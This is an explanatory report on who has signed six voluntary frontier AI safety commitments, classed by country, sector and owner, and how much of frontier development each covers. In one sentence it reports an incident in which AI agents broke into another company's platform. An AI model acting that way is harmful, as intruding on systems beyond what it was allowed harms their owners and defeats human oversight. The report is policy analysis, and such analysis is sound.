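# Who signs voluntary frontier AI safety commitments, by country and ownership, and whether it matters

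## What the commitments are and how their signatories can be classed

Voluntary frontier AI safety commitments are public promises by developers of the most capable AI systems about how they will test, secure and release those systems. Governments and industry bodies have brokered six sets of promises since July 2023: two in the United States, one jointly by the United Kingdom and South Korea, and one each in China, the European Union and India. The signatories differ between sets, and several leading developers are missing from each.

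Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images. The models that count as frontier change as capabilities improve. The Seoul text applies only to models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". It is reproduced as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a public collection of AI policy documents. On a strict reading, the commitments can stop applying to a signatory if its models fall behind those of its rivals. The looser "at or near" definition still includes such companies.

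Few organisations can afford the chips and staff that these models need. Most are in the United States (including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) or China (Alibaba, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu). A few are elsewhere, such as Mistral in France.

### Why promises came before laws

Governments turned to voluntary commitments in 2023 because they had no laws ready. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as "an important bridge to government action", with an executive order and bipartisan legislation to follow. A voluntary commitment takes weeks to agree, while a statute can take years, and a government that is unsure what a good rule would contain can learn from watching companies try to meet their commitments. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley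 Park in November 2023, the British government encouraged developers to publish their safety policies so that outsiders could see how they were putting earlier commitments into practice, according to its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023).

Many supporters of the commitments also saw them as a first step. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". China has followed this sequence before. An industry pledge and a set of recommendations from 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of its regulation on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer,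 2025).

The sequence has not held everywhere. The EU passed its AI Act first, then had the code written to help companies comply. In the United States in 2026, the promises more or less took the place of a law. The Trump administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation in favour of what the president called "tremendous self-policing", according to a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts, *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Even so, the signatories of the 2026 accord accepted wording that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026).

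### What counts as a voluntary commitment

A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no law requires it to make and that carries no legal penalty of its own if broken. A law, by contrast, binds companies that never agreed to it, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. Other laws still apply to companies that make voluntary commitments. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating several AI companies, according to Baker Botts. A company that advertised a safety promise and then ignored it might face a deception claim, but the penalty would come from consumer law.

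The EU code is the least clearly voluntary of the six texts. Signing is optional, but the AI Act's duties are binding, and a developer that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. The European Commission offers signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. None of the other five texts comes with a legal inducement of this kind.

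Unlike a shared commitment, a company's own safety policy is written by the company alone, which can also rewrite it alone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of such policies by a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, notes that developers may update them as their understanding of the risks grows. Several companies share the text of a commitment, so no single signatory can quietly change it. Under the Seoul commitments, each signatory promises to publish such a policy, called a safety framework, stating which severe risks it tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when that level is reached. Each company chooses its own limit, so how demanding the Seoul commitments are for a given company depends partly on its framework.

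Declarations signed by states do not bind companies, even politically, but they are easily confused with company promises because the same summits often produce both. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and ninety-two countries endorsed the Delhi declaration in 2026, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026). Whether a government signs is a poor guide to what its companies will do. Neither China nor the United Arab Emirates endorsed the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, yet Zhipu, a Chinese developer, and two Emirati organisations signed the company commitments at the same summit.

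### The six texts

- 21 July 2023, the 2023 White House commitments. President Biden convened seven companies, which made eight promises on safety, security and trust, as set out in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and a sixteenth in July 2024.
- 21 May 2024, the Seoul commitments. The UK and South Korea secured them from 16 organisations, with the aim that each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records further signatories on 7 February 2025, which brought the total to 20.
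- December 2024, the China commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance issued six promises on risk management, testing, data, infrastructure, transparency and research, as a form of industry self-regulation. The alliance works under the guidance of the industry ministry, so this is less purely an industry text than its name suggests.
- 10 July 2025, the EU code. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Its purpose is to help developers comply with the AI Act.
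- 19 February 2026, the New Delhi commitments. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced them at the India AI Impact Summit, as reported in ThePrint's *Leading AI firms, Indian innovators make ‘New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments’* (2026). Signatories promise to publish aggregate data on how people use their systems and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures.
- 29 September 2026, the 2026 White House accord. Six companies signed a one-page text on internal controls, internal checking teams, external auditors and board oversight, which Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes. On 3 December the White House announced target dates, among them an external auditor for each company by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

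Unlike the others, the two New Delhi commitments don't concern severe risk. This report includes them because the New Delhi summit is part of the same series as Bletchley and Seoul, and because several of the same developers signed.

In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state think tank that serves as the alliance's secretariat, led the release of the *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). It repeats most of the China commitments and adds material on misuse in high-risk settings and on international cooperation, so it makes sense to treat it as an extension of them. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary regime under which the US government examines frontier models before their release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The framework behind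 the US regime was still confidential in September, when advocacy groups asked for its release in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). Anything companies have agreed to under it falls outside the six because it is not a public promise.

### Country, sector and owner

A company can have its headquarters in one country, its legal registration in a second and its training computers in a third. Headquarters is the most useful of these for counting signatories. The Seoul text itself defines a signatory's "home government" as that of the country where it has its headquarters, and gives that government a possible role in setting risk limits. By this rule Google DeepMind, which works from London, counts as American along with its parent. (The British list has "Google / Google DeepMind" as a single entry.)

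Place of incorporation misleads more often than it helps when classing signatories by country. The parent companies of Alibaba and Tencent are incorporated in the Cayman Islands, though both are regarded as Chinese developers. Incorporation does matter for identifying which company made a commitment. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists mainland operating companies as the first signatories of the China commitments, and ByteDance appears only through a subsidiary, Beijing Volcano Engine. The list does not make clear whether a subsidiary's commitment covers the parent's other research teams.

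Place of training means the country where the computers used to train the model are located. It determines which government can inspect the data centre or block its supply of chips, so it is important for export controls. Developers often do not publish it, so it cannot be the basis for a full count.

Signatories can be classed by sector as model developers, which train general-purpose models; cloud and chip suppliers, which provide the computing power; and deployers, which build products on models that others have trained. Many of the promises constrain only developers. For example, all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments promised to protect unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model), but this requires almost nothing of a company with no frontier model of its own.

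Many firms do more than one of these things. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, but they count as developers because they also train models meant to rival the leading ones. Nvidia publishes models, but its importance to the frontier comes from its chips, so it fits better as a supplier. Salesforce and Palantir, which joined the 2023 White House commitments in the second round with Nvidia, are mainly deployers. Scale AI, from the same round, sells training data and fits none of the classes well, but supplier is the closest.

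Ownership is harder, because what matters is control, and control does not always follow the share register.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Founder-controlled | One or more founders hold most of the votes | Meta |
| Listed | Shares trade publicly and neither a founder nor a government has control | Microsoft |
| State-owned | A government holds a controlling share, directly or through another body it controls | China Mobile |
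| State-backed | No controlling government share, but dependence on a government for capital, contracts, computing power or permission | G42 (see below) |

Meta's shares also trade publicly, but Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes, so the company is classed by who controls it. When OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, both were private companies in which a non-profit or a trust had a say over the board alongside outside investors. Neither fits any of the table's four rows, so they need a residual class for privately held firms with no controlling founder. A signatory's class can also change after it signs, as can the company itself. Elon Musk signed the 2026 accord for xAI, and by December the White House was listing the signatory as SpaceX.

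Every developer needs some government's permission to operate, so counting permission as state backing would put nearly all of them in that class. A workable test is whether the developer could keep building models near the frontier if the government withdrew its support. Applying this test takes judgement, and people will disagree about particular firms.

### Two hard cases

The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research institute in Abu Dhabi, signed the Seoul commitments. It has no shareholders in the ordinary sense, so a test for a controlling share would miss it. But it belongs with the state-owned developers, because the government founded and funds it, which amounts to at least as much control as a majority holding would give. It is classed by sector as an AI developer rather than a research body because it trains language models and, in the words of its chief executive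 in the UK government announcement, is "committed to open source" them. Its models therefore reach the public just as a company's do.

G42, another Seoul signatory from Abu Dhabi, is a private technology company whose shareholders include Microsoft and Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund (an investment fund that a state owns). A minority stake like Mubadala's does not make a company state-owned. Anthropic has taken money from the sovereign funds of Singapore and Qatar, and few people would say that either government directs it. But G42 has other ties to the state. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser, and its access to advanced chips has depended on talks between governments. State-backed therefore seems the right class. Someone who gives more weight to the chairman's office than to the shareholdings could reasonably class G42 as state-owned, so any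 conclusion about state ownership that depends on its classification should be treated as tentative.

### Breadth, depth and their effects

Breadth is how many developers, countries and kinds of owner a commitment covers, and how much of frontier development they account for. A commitment with more signatories can still cover a smaller share of the frontier. The China commitments began with 17 signatories and the 2026 accord has six, but the six include most of the leading American developers. No method of measuring the share is agreed, and counting leading models, computing power or users could each give a different ranking. Breadth also depends on whether the commitments are counted separately or together. Singer found in January 2025 that most of the companies producing powerful generative models had signed either the Seoul or the China commitments, though only Zhipu had signed both.

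A commitment's depth is how far it goes beyond what its signatories would have done anyway, so the same text can have different depth for different companies. Six developers (Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta) had already published safety policies before the Bletchley summit, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. All six later signed at Seoul. The promise to publish a framework added less for them than for the other ten original signatories, although the Seoul text also required explicit risk limits, which not all of the earlier policies contained. A strictly worded promise can still have little depth. Signatories at Seoul promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if its risks stay too high, but a company that sets its limit high enough may never have to act on that promise.

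Depth concerns only what a company promises. A commitment constrains safety practice if it leads a signatory to do something costly that it would otherwise have skipped, such as delaying a release or paying for an outside test. Even if all six signatories of the 2026 accord hire auditors by the December date, the accord may not be the reason. They signed two months after the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into another company's platform, and that incident alone might have led them to hire auditors. Better evidence of constraint would be a change in signatories' conduct that comparable non-signatories did not make and that no law or incident explains.

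Commitments fragment safety practice if developers who sign different texts end up with tests, risk limits or reports that conflict or that outsiders cannot compare. Six texts can exist without causing this. Singer found similar and sometimes identical language in the Seoul and China commitments, and a developer that tests its models for dangerous abilities before release could satisfy the testing provisions of both. The texts differ on limits. Seoul signatories promise to define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, whereas signatories in China promise "realistic safety risk baselines" but have no duty to stop if they cross one.

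Fragmentation could also arise among companies that sign the same text. Seoul signatories are to define their thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", and governments in Washington, Beijing and Abu Dhabi may well give different advice. When the UK government announced the commitments, Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, said that thresholds need to be interoperable, meaning that a limit in one company or country should be understandable and usable in another. A commitment could gain signatories from every major AI country without their thresholds being interoperable.

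## Who has signed, by country and by owner

Fifty-seven organisations have signed at least one of the six texts. Forty-two signed only one, and none has signed all six. The texts have 92 signatures in total: 16 for the 2023 White House commitments, 20 for Seoul, 17 for China, 22 for the EU code, 11 for New Delhi and 6 for the 2026 accord.

The table classifies the organisations by headquarters, sector and owner, with those on the most lists at the top. "Private" covers the remaining unlisted companies, in which no founder clearly holds most of the votes. Ownership is recorded as of each organisation's first signing, so Zhipu and MiniMax count as private, though both have since listed in Hong Kong. WH23 stands for the 2023 White House commitments, WH26 for the 2026 accord and Delhi for the New Delhi commitments.

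| Signatory | Headquarters | Sector | Owner | Texts signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | US | Developer | Private | WH23, Seoul, EU, Delhi, WH26 |
| Google | US | Developer | Founder-controlled | WH23, Seoul, EU, Delhi, WH26 |
| Amazon, Microsoft | US | Developer | Listed | WH23, Seoul, EU, Delhi |
| Cohere | Canada | Developer | Private | WH23, Seoul, EU, Delhi |
| Meta | US | Developer | Founder-controlled | WH23, Seoul, Delhi, WH26 |
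| xAI (now SpaceX) | US | Developer | Founder-controlled | Seoul, EU (one chapter), WH26 |
| Nvidia | US | Supplier | Listed | WH23, Seoul, WH26 |
| IBM | US | Developer | Listed | WH23, Seoul, EU |
| Inflection AI | US | Developer | Private | WH23, Seoul |
| Mistral AI | France | Developer | Private | Seoul, EU |
| 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu | China | Developer | Private | Seoul, China |
| Magic | US | Developer | Private | Seoul |
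| Naver | South Korea | Developer | Listed | Seoul |
| Samsung Electronics | South Korea | Supplier | Listed | Seoul |
| G42 | UAE | Developer | State-backed | Seoul |
| Technology Innovation Institute | UAE | Developer | State-owned | Seoul |
| Adobe, Apple, Salesforce | US | Deployer | Listed | WH23 |
| Palantir | US | Deployer | Founder-controlled | WH23 |
| Scale AI | US | Supplier | Private | WH23 |
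| Stability AI | UK | Developer | Private | WH23 |
| Alibaba, iFlytek, SenseTime, Tencent | China | Developer | Listed | China |
| Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek | China | Developer | Founder-controlled | China |
| Ant | China | Developer | Private | China |
| China Mobile, China Telecom AI | China | Developer | State-owned | China |
| Huawei | China | Supplier | Private | China |
| Fourth Paradigm | China | Deployer | Listed | China |
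| 360 Security | China | Deployer | Founder-controlled | China |
| Megvii | China | Deployer | Private | China |
| ServiceNow | US | Deployer | Listed | EU |
| WRITER | US | Developer | Private | EU |
| LINAGORA, Pleias | France | Developer | Private | EU |
| Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs | Germany | Developer | Private | EU |
| Almawave, Domyn | Italy | Developer | Private | EU |
| Fastweb | Italy | Developer | State-owned | EU |
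| Dweve | Netherlands | Developer | Private | EU |
| Bria AI | Israel | Developer | Private | EU |
| AI Studio Delta, Open Hippo | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | EU |
| BharatGen | India | Developer | State-owned | Delhi |
| Gnani.ai, Sarvam, Soket | India | Developer | Private | Delhi |

Most of the signatories' names come from the bodies that brokered the commitments. For the 2023 White House commitments, EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the first seven companies, and the White House named eight more that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024) reports that Apple also signed. The lists rarely give a signatory's country and never its owner, so the country and owner columns involve some judgement.

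A few of these classifications could go the other way. Palantir's founders have special shares that fix their votes at just under half, which in practice gives them control. Samsung and Huawei both train models, but they count as suppliers, like Nvidia, because their importance to the frontier comes from chips. Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, meets the test for state ownership because the Swiss government owns just over half of its parent, Swisscom, though few people would call Fastweb a state developer. BharatGen builds models with Indian government money and is led from a public university in Mumbai, so it belongs in the same class as the Technology Innovation Institute.

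The New Delhi list is the least certain of the six because accounts of it differ. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* names only the four Indian signatories. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* adds Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, for a total of nine. *The Big Picture*, from the consultancy The Asia Group, also includes Amazon and Cohere, and the table uses its list of eleven. If the right number is nine, the total number of signatures falls from 92 to 90, but the number of organisations stays at 57 because Amazon and Cohere signed other texts.

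### Counts by country

The Seoul commitments have the most varied membership of the six. The 16 organisations in the UK government announcement of May 2024 were nine American, two South Korean, two Emirati and one each from Canada, China and France. Two American and two Chinese companies joined in February 2025. That brought the total to 20, with 11 from the United States, three from China, two each from South Korea and the UAE, and one each from Canada and France.

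Fourteen of the 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments are American. The exceptions are Cohere, headquartered in Toronto, and Stability AI, headquartered in London, although the White House described all 15 earlier signatories as "leading U.S. AI companies" when Apple joined. All six signatories of the 2026 accord are American. All 17 signatories of the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are Chinese.

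The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, plus xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Nine of these 22 companies are American and nine have their headquarters in the EU: three in France, three in Italy, two in Germany and one in the Netherlands. Cohere is Canadian and Bria AI is Israeli. AI Studio Delta and Open Hippo are too obscure to place with confidence. If both are from the EU, then EU companies make up half of the list. No Chinese company has signed, although several offer their models to European users.

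Six of the eleven New Delhi signatories are American, four are Indian and one is Canadian; again, none is Chinese. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* quotes one participant as saying that "Chinese participation was almost nonexistent" and notes that the summit overlapped with Chinese New Year. The holiday explains the missing delegates better than the missing signatures, since a company can sign without attending. Relations between the governments may also have mattered. Fortune's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that on the sidelines of the summit India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains meant to counter Chinese AI. But the Chinese government endorsed the summit's declaration, so it was not boycotting the event.

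Across all six texts, 18 of the 57 organisations are American and 17 are Chinese. India has four, France and Italy three each, and Germany, South Korea and the UAE two each. Britain, Canada, Israel and the Netherlands have one each, and the country of the other two is unclear. American organisations account for 46 of the 92 signatures, about 2.6 each, while Chinese ones account for 20, about 1.2 each. None of the 55 organisations whose country is clear comes from Japan, Russia or Saudi Arabia, although all three have companies training large language models.

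### Owners and lines of business

Of the 57 signatories, 26 are private companies, 15 are listed companies, 8 are controlled by their founders, 5 are state-owned, 1 is state-backed, and 2 have unclear ownership. Governments own or back at most six of the 55 that can be classified. Two of those six are on the Chinese list, two on the Seoul list, one on the EU list and one on the New Delhi list, and none are on either American list.

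This count depends on how strictly one applies the test for state backing. Zhipu has taken money from several Chinese local governments' investment funds, and Sarvam, Soket and Gnani.ai have received subsidised computing power from India's national AI programme. If these four could not have kept training large models without that help, there would be ten state-linked signatories. Even then, most Chinese signatories would be privately owned or listed.

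Founder control is most common among signatories to the accord, which has the shortest list. Founders hold most of the votes at three of its six signatories (Google, Meta and xAI), compared with 8 of the 57 overall. Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who control Meta and xAI, each signed in person, according to the Hindustan Times.

By sector, 43 of the organisations are developers, 8 are deployers, 4 are suppliers and 2 are unclear. The 2023 White House list has the largest share of companies that aren't developers, at 6 of 16. Its first seven signatories all trained general-purpose models. Of the nine that followed, only Cohere, IBM and Stability AI trained such models as a main business. Nvidia and Scale AI were suppliers, and Adobe, Apple, Palantir and Salesforce were deployers.

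The White House had to change the text to fit the newcomers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time. Salesforce or Adobe could have signed that version without ever training a model it covered. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own most advanced model. This gave the newcomers something to comply with, although the promise on model weights still suited some of them badly.

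The Chinese list has a similar mix, with 13 developers, one supplier (Huawei) and three deployers: Megvii (image recognition), Fourth Paradigm (business software) and 360 Security (antivirus and network security). Seoul's 20 signatories include no deployers, only 18 developers and two suppliers, Nvidia and Samsung.

### Overlaps between the lists

Three companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, are on both the Seoul list and the first Chinese list. The two lists together therefore cover 20 + 17 − 3 = 34 organisations. The overlap is easy to miss, because the Chinese list uses registered names. MiniMax appears there as Shanghai Xiyu Technology and 01.AI as Beijing Zero One Everything Technology. (DeepSeek is Beijing DeepQuest in the English version.)

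Singer correctly found in January 2025 that only Zhipu had signed both the Seoul and the Chinese commitments. Zhipu signed at Seoul seven months before the Chinese text existed. MiniMax and 01.AI signed the Chinese commitments in December 2024 and joined the Seoul list two months later.

Only these three organisations link the Chinese list to any of the other five. They are much smaller than Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, none of which has signed a text outside China. Alibaba and Tencent have invested in both MiniMax and Zhipu, and Xiaomi has invested in Zhipu, according to MLex (2025). But these investments don't extend the Seoul commitments to the investors' own models, because a company's signature doesn't bind its investors.

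Counting the other signatories brings the total from 34 to 57. The 2023 White House list adds six organisations: Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. The EU code adds 13, and the New Delhi commitments add the four Indian signatories. The 2026 accord adds none, because all six of its signatories had already signed at Seoul.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed every text except the Chinese one. Amazon, Cohere, Meta and Microsoft have each signed four of those five texts. Meta did not sign the EU code, which it said restricted innovation, and the other three did not sign the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft and Amazon were at the White House for the accord's launch but did not sign. xAI has signed three texts. It had barely launched when the first White House round took place in July 2023,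 and it did not join that list later.

Thirty-three of the 57 have signed only one text, which their own government, the EU or a domestic industry body brokered. Fourteen of them are Chinese, 8 are from the EU, 5 are American, 4 are Indian and 2 are South Korean. The five American companies (Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI) are all deployers or suppliers. No American company with a frontier model has signed only American texts.

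Of the six texts, Cohere and the Emirati organisations have signed only ones brokered abroad, since neither Canada nor the UAE brokered any. Canada has its own voluntary code for generative AI, but it is not one of the six.

### Who leads in late 2026, and who is missing

Anthropic and OpenAI make the highest-rated models in late 2026, and Google, Meta and xAI are the other American developers arguably close behind. All five have signed the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord. The main gap is that Meta has not signed the EU code.

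Coverage is much thinner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers lead in these models. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent have signed only the Chinese text, and two of the strongest developers, Moonshot AI and Xiaomi, are not on any of the six lists. Xiaomi started working on large models later than most of its rivals, which may be why it was absent in December 2024. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, was already one of China's best-known AI start-ups by then, so a late start doesn't explain its absence.

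The alliance described its 17 names as the first companies to sign, so Moonshot or Xiaomi could have joined since. They may also follow similar practices without having promised to. But neither company appears on the lists of signatories that outsiders can check.

The comparison with Nvidia is awkward for anyone who treats the lists as a map of the frontier. Nvidia has signed three texts and Moonshot none. Yet Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 53.9 on the intelligence index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 47.7, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. Both are open-weight models. (Nemotron 3 Ultra has 550 billion parameters, so Nvidia's place among the suppliers is becoming harder to defend.)

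Two smaller American developers, Arcee AI and Reflection, have also signed none of the six safety texts. Both publish the weights of their models, and both joined Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs in signing the industry letter on open weights that Tom's Hardware describes. A start-up may reasonably think that commitments about the world's most advanced models don't concern it yet, though Magic signed at Seoul as a start-up with no widely used model.

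Some signatories have left the frontier or were never on it. Microsoft hired Inflection's best-known founders and most of its staff in March 2024, two months before Inflection signed at Seoul, and Inflection turned to business software. 01.AI joined the Seoul list in February 2025, a month after its founder, Kai-Fu Lee, said it would stop trying to train the very largest models. Aleph Alpha had moved from competing on large models to helping companies and governments use them before it signed the EU code. Read strictly, the Seoul text commits companies in this position to very little.

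These signatures still have some value, because a company can return to the frontier, as Meta and Google have each done after a weak period, and its existing promise would then apply. But a count that gives Inflection the same weight as OpenAI is a poor measure of how much of today's frontier development the commitments cover.

### Counting heads and counting capability

One way to correct for this is to count only the developers that are most plausibly at or near the frontier. The table below counts twelve: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States; Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Xiaomi and Zhipu in China; and Mistral in France.

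| Text | Signatories | American | Chinese | Other or unclear | Of the twelve leading developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House | 16 | 14 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Seoul | 20 | 11 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| China | 17 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| EU code | 22 | 9 | 0 | 13 | 5 |
| New Delhi | 11 | 6 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 2026 White House | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The 2026 accord has six signatories and the EU code has almost four times as many, but each covers five of the twelve leading developers, though the code covers xAI only partially. The 2023 White House list is the third longest of the lists outside China, but it covers fewer leading developers than the accord.

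The Seoul commitments have the most leading developers, with seven of the twelve. The Chinese list adds Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent, for a total of ten. The other four texts add 23 more organisations, none of them a leading developer. If the main concern is severe risks from the most capable models, this suggests that most of the growth in membership since 2024 has done little to broaden coverage.

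The choice of twelve is debatable, since ByteDance and MiniMax could well be included. Adding them would raise Seoul to eight of 14 and the Chinese list to six. Seoul would still lead, and the Chinese list would move into second place, ahead of the EU code and the 2026 accord with five each. If only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI count, every text outside China covers all three and the Chinese text covers none.

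A finer method would weight each developer by a capability score, but adding up raw scores gives nearly the same result as counting developers, because scores near the frontier are close together. On the figures above, Moonshot would count for about 13% more than Nvidia. The result depends mostly on the cut-off, which determines whether a developer with a score of 40, for example, counts at 40 or not at all.

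Weighting signatories by computing power would shift the result much further in the other direction, because computing power differs between companies by far more than index scores do. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five leading American developers on the Seoul list had ten times the computing power of each of the other 15 signatories. The five would then hold 77% of the total (50 of 65 units), although they are only 25% of the signatories. Real shares would be harder to calculate because developers seldom publish how much computing power they use for training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also rent out much of theirs, so one data centre could count towards two signatories.

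Weighting by computing power would also make the absence of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot from the Seoul list look less serious than weighting by capability would. Chinese developers have had less access to advanced chips than American ones but have still produced strong models. When DeepSeek's app became widely popular in early 2025, MLex noted reports that its model did not need Nvidia's most powerful chips. Capability seems the better guide to severe risks, since the harm a model can do depends on its abilities rather than on the computing power used to train it. But computing power may better predict who will lead in two years.

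### How the lists have changed

Eight of the first 16 signatories at Seoul had agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to give deeper access to their models before release, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, which called the earlier list Western-centric. The Seoul list doubled that number and added the first Chinese, Korean and Emirati signatories.

Nvidia and three start-ups (01.AI, MiniMax and Magic) joined on 7 February 2025. China's share of signatories rose from 1 in 16 (6%) to 3 in 20 (15%), while the American share barely changed, from 56% to 55%. The British government published the new names without explaining how the companies had come to join, and its technology ministry did not respond to MLex's request for comment. The timing suggests a push to add signatories before the Paris summit, which began three days later, on the date by which signatories were supposed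 to have published their safety frameworks.

The EU code is the only one of the six whose list of signatories has visibly shrunk. Kroet reported 26 signatories on 1 August 2025 in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Developers with a model already on the market had to sign before that date, while others could join later, which helps explain why so many signed at once. The list then grew slightly, to 28 full signatories plus xAI in an earlier copy of the European Commission page, but a later copy shows 21 plus xAI.

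Eight names disappeared between the two copies: Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa and Virtuo Turing. One, AI Studio Delta, was added, so the number of full signatories fell by a quarter, from 28 to 21. None of the eight removed was a leading developer. The Commission's page gives no reason for the removals, but it says that providers of general-purpose models may sign. None of the eight is known for training such a model, so the most likely explanation is that the Commission or the companies themselves concluded that they didn't qualify.

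The accord's membership has not changed since its launch. The six companies that CNA reported meeting administration officials on 3 December were the same six that signed in September, with xAI now under the name SpaceX. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in early 2026, and some coverage of the Grok models calls the developer SpaceXAI. All three names refer to one developer, so merging the lists by name alone would count it twice and give a total of 58 organisations.

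## The view that as many developers as possible should sign

Some supporters of voluntary commitments think it matters most that as many developers as possible sign, in as many countries as possible. The British and South Korean governments made this case when they announced the Seoul commitments in May 2024. Lee Jong Ho, South Korea's science minister, said that AI safety "cannot be achieved by the efforts of a single country or company alone". Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called it a world first that leading companies from so many places were "all agreeing to the same commitments", according to the UK government. Eight months later Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, wrote that the commitments would achieve less without "buy-in from one of the two most important countries" in frontier AI.

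The argument has three premises:

- Severe harms from AI cross borders, so one careless developer can undo the care of the rest. Yi Zeng, the Chinese researcher who called for interoperable thresholds, spoke of safety "not only for the self, but also for others".
- Companies accept the costs of safety more readily when their rivals bear them too. Supporters seldom say this outright, but it seems to be part of what Singer means when he describes voluntary commitments as a way of creating "a floor".
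- A shared text gives governments something to build on. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that the Seoul commitments help lay "the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

If all three hold, leaving out a capable developer is a serious loss, while adding a weak one does little harm.

### What Seoul signatories promise

The Seoul text, as reproduced in AGORA, groups eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes. The first outcome is that companies identify, assess and manage risks. They promise to assess a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they will stay within them, and decide in advance what they will do if a model reaches one.

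The thresholds apply to the risk that remains after safeguards. Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to give a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon, and its tests show that the model could do this without safeguards. The company can still release the model if it adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse and monitoring how people use it, and judges that the remaining risk is below the threshold. If no safeguards can reduce the risk that far, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

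A company may define its thresholds by a model's capabilities, its estimated risk, its safeguards or the setting in which people use it. A limit on the probability of harm is closer to what people care about than a limit on capability, but much harder to measure. Under the text, it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", whatever their type, and companies are to give specific examples of intolerable situations.

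The second outcome is accountability inside the company, which means assigning roles, responsibilities and enough resources to keep the promises. The third is transparency. Signatories promise to report publicly on how they are carrying out the commitments, but may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share those details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. They also promise to explain how outsiders take part in assessing their models, "if at all", so a company could comply by saying that none do.

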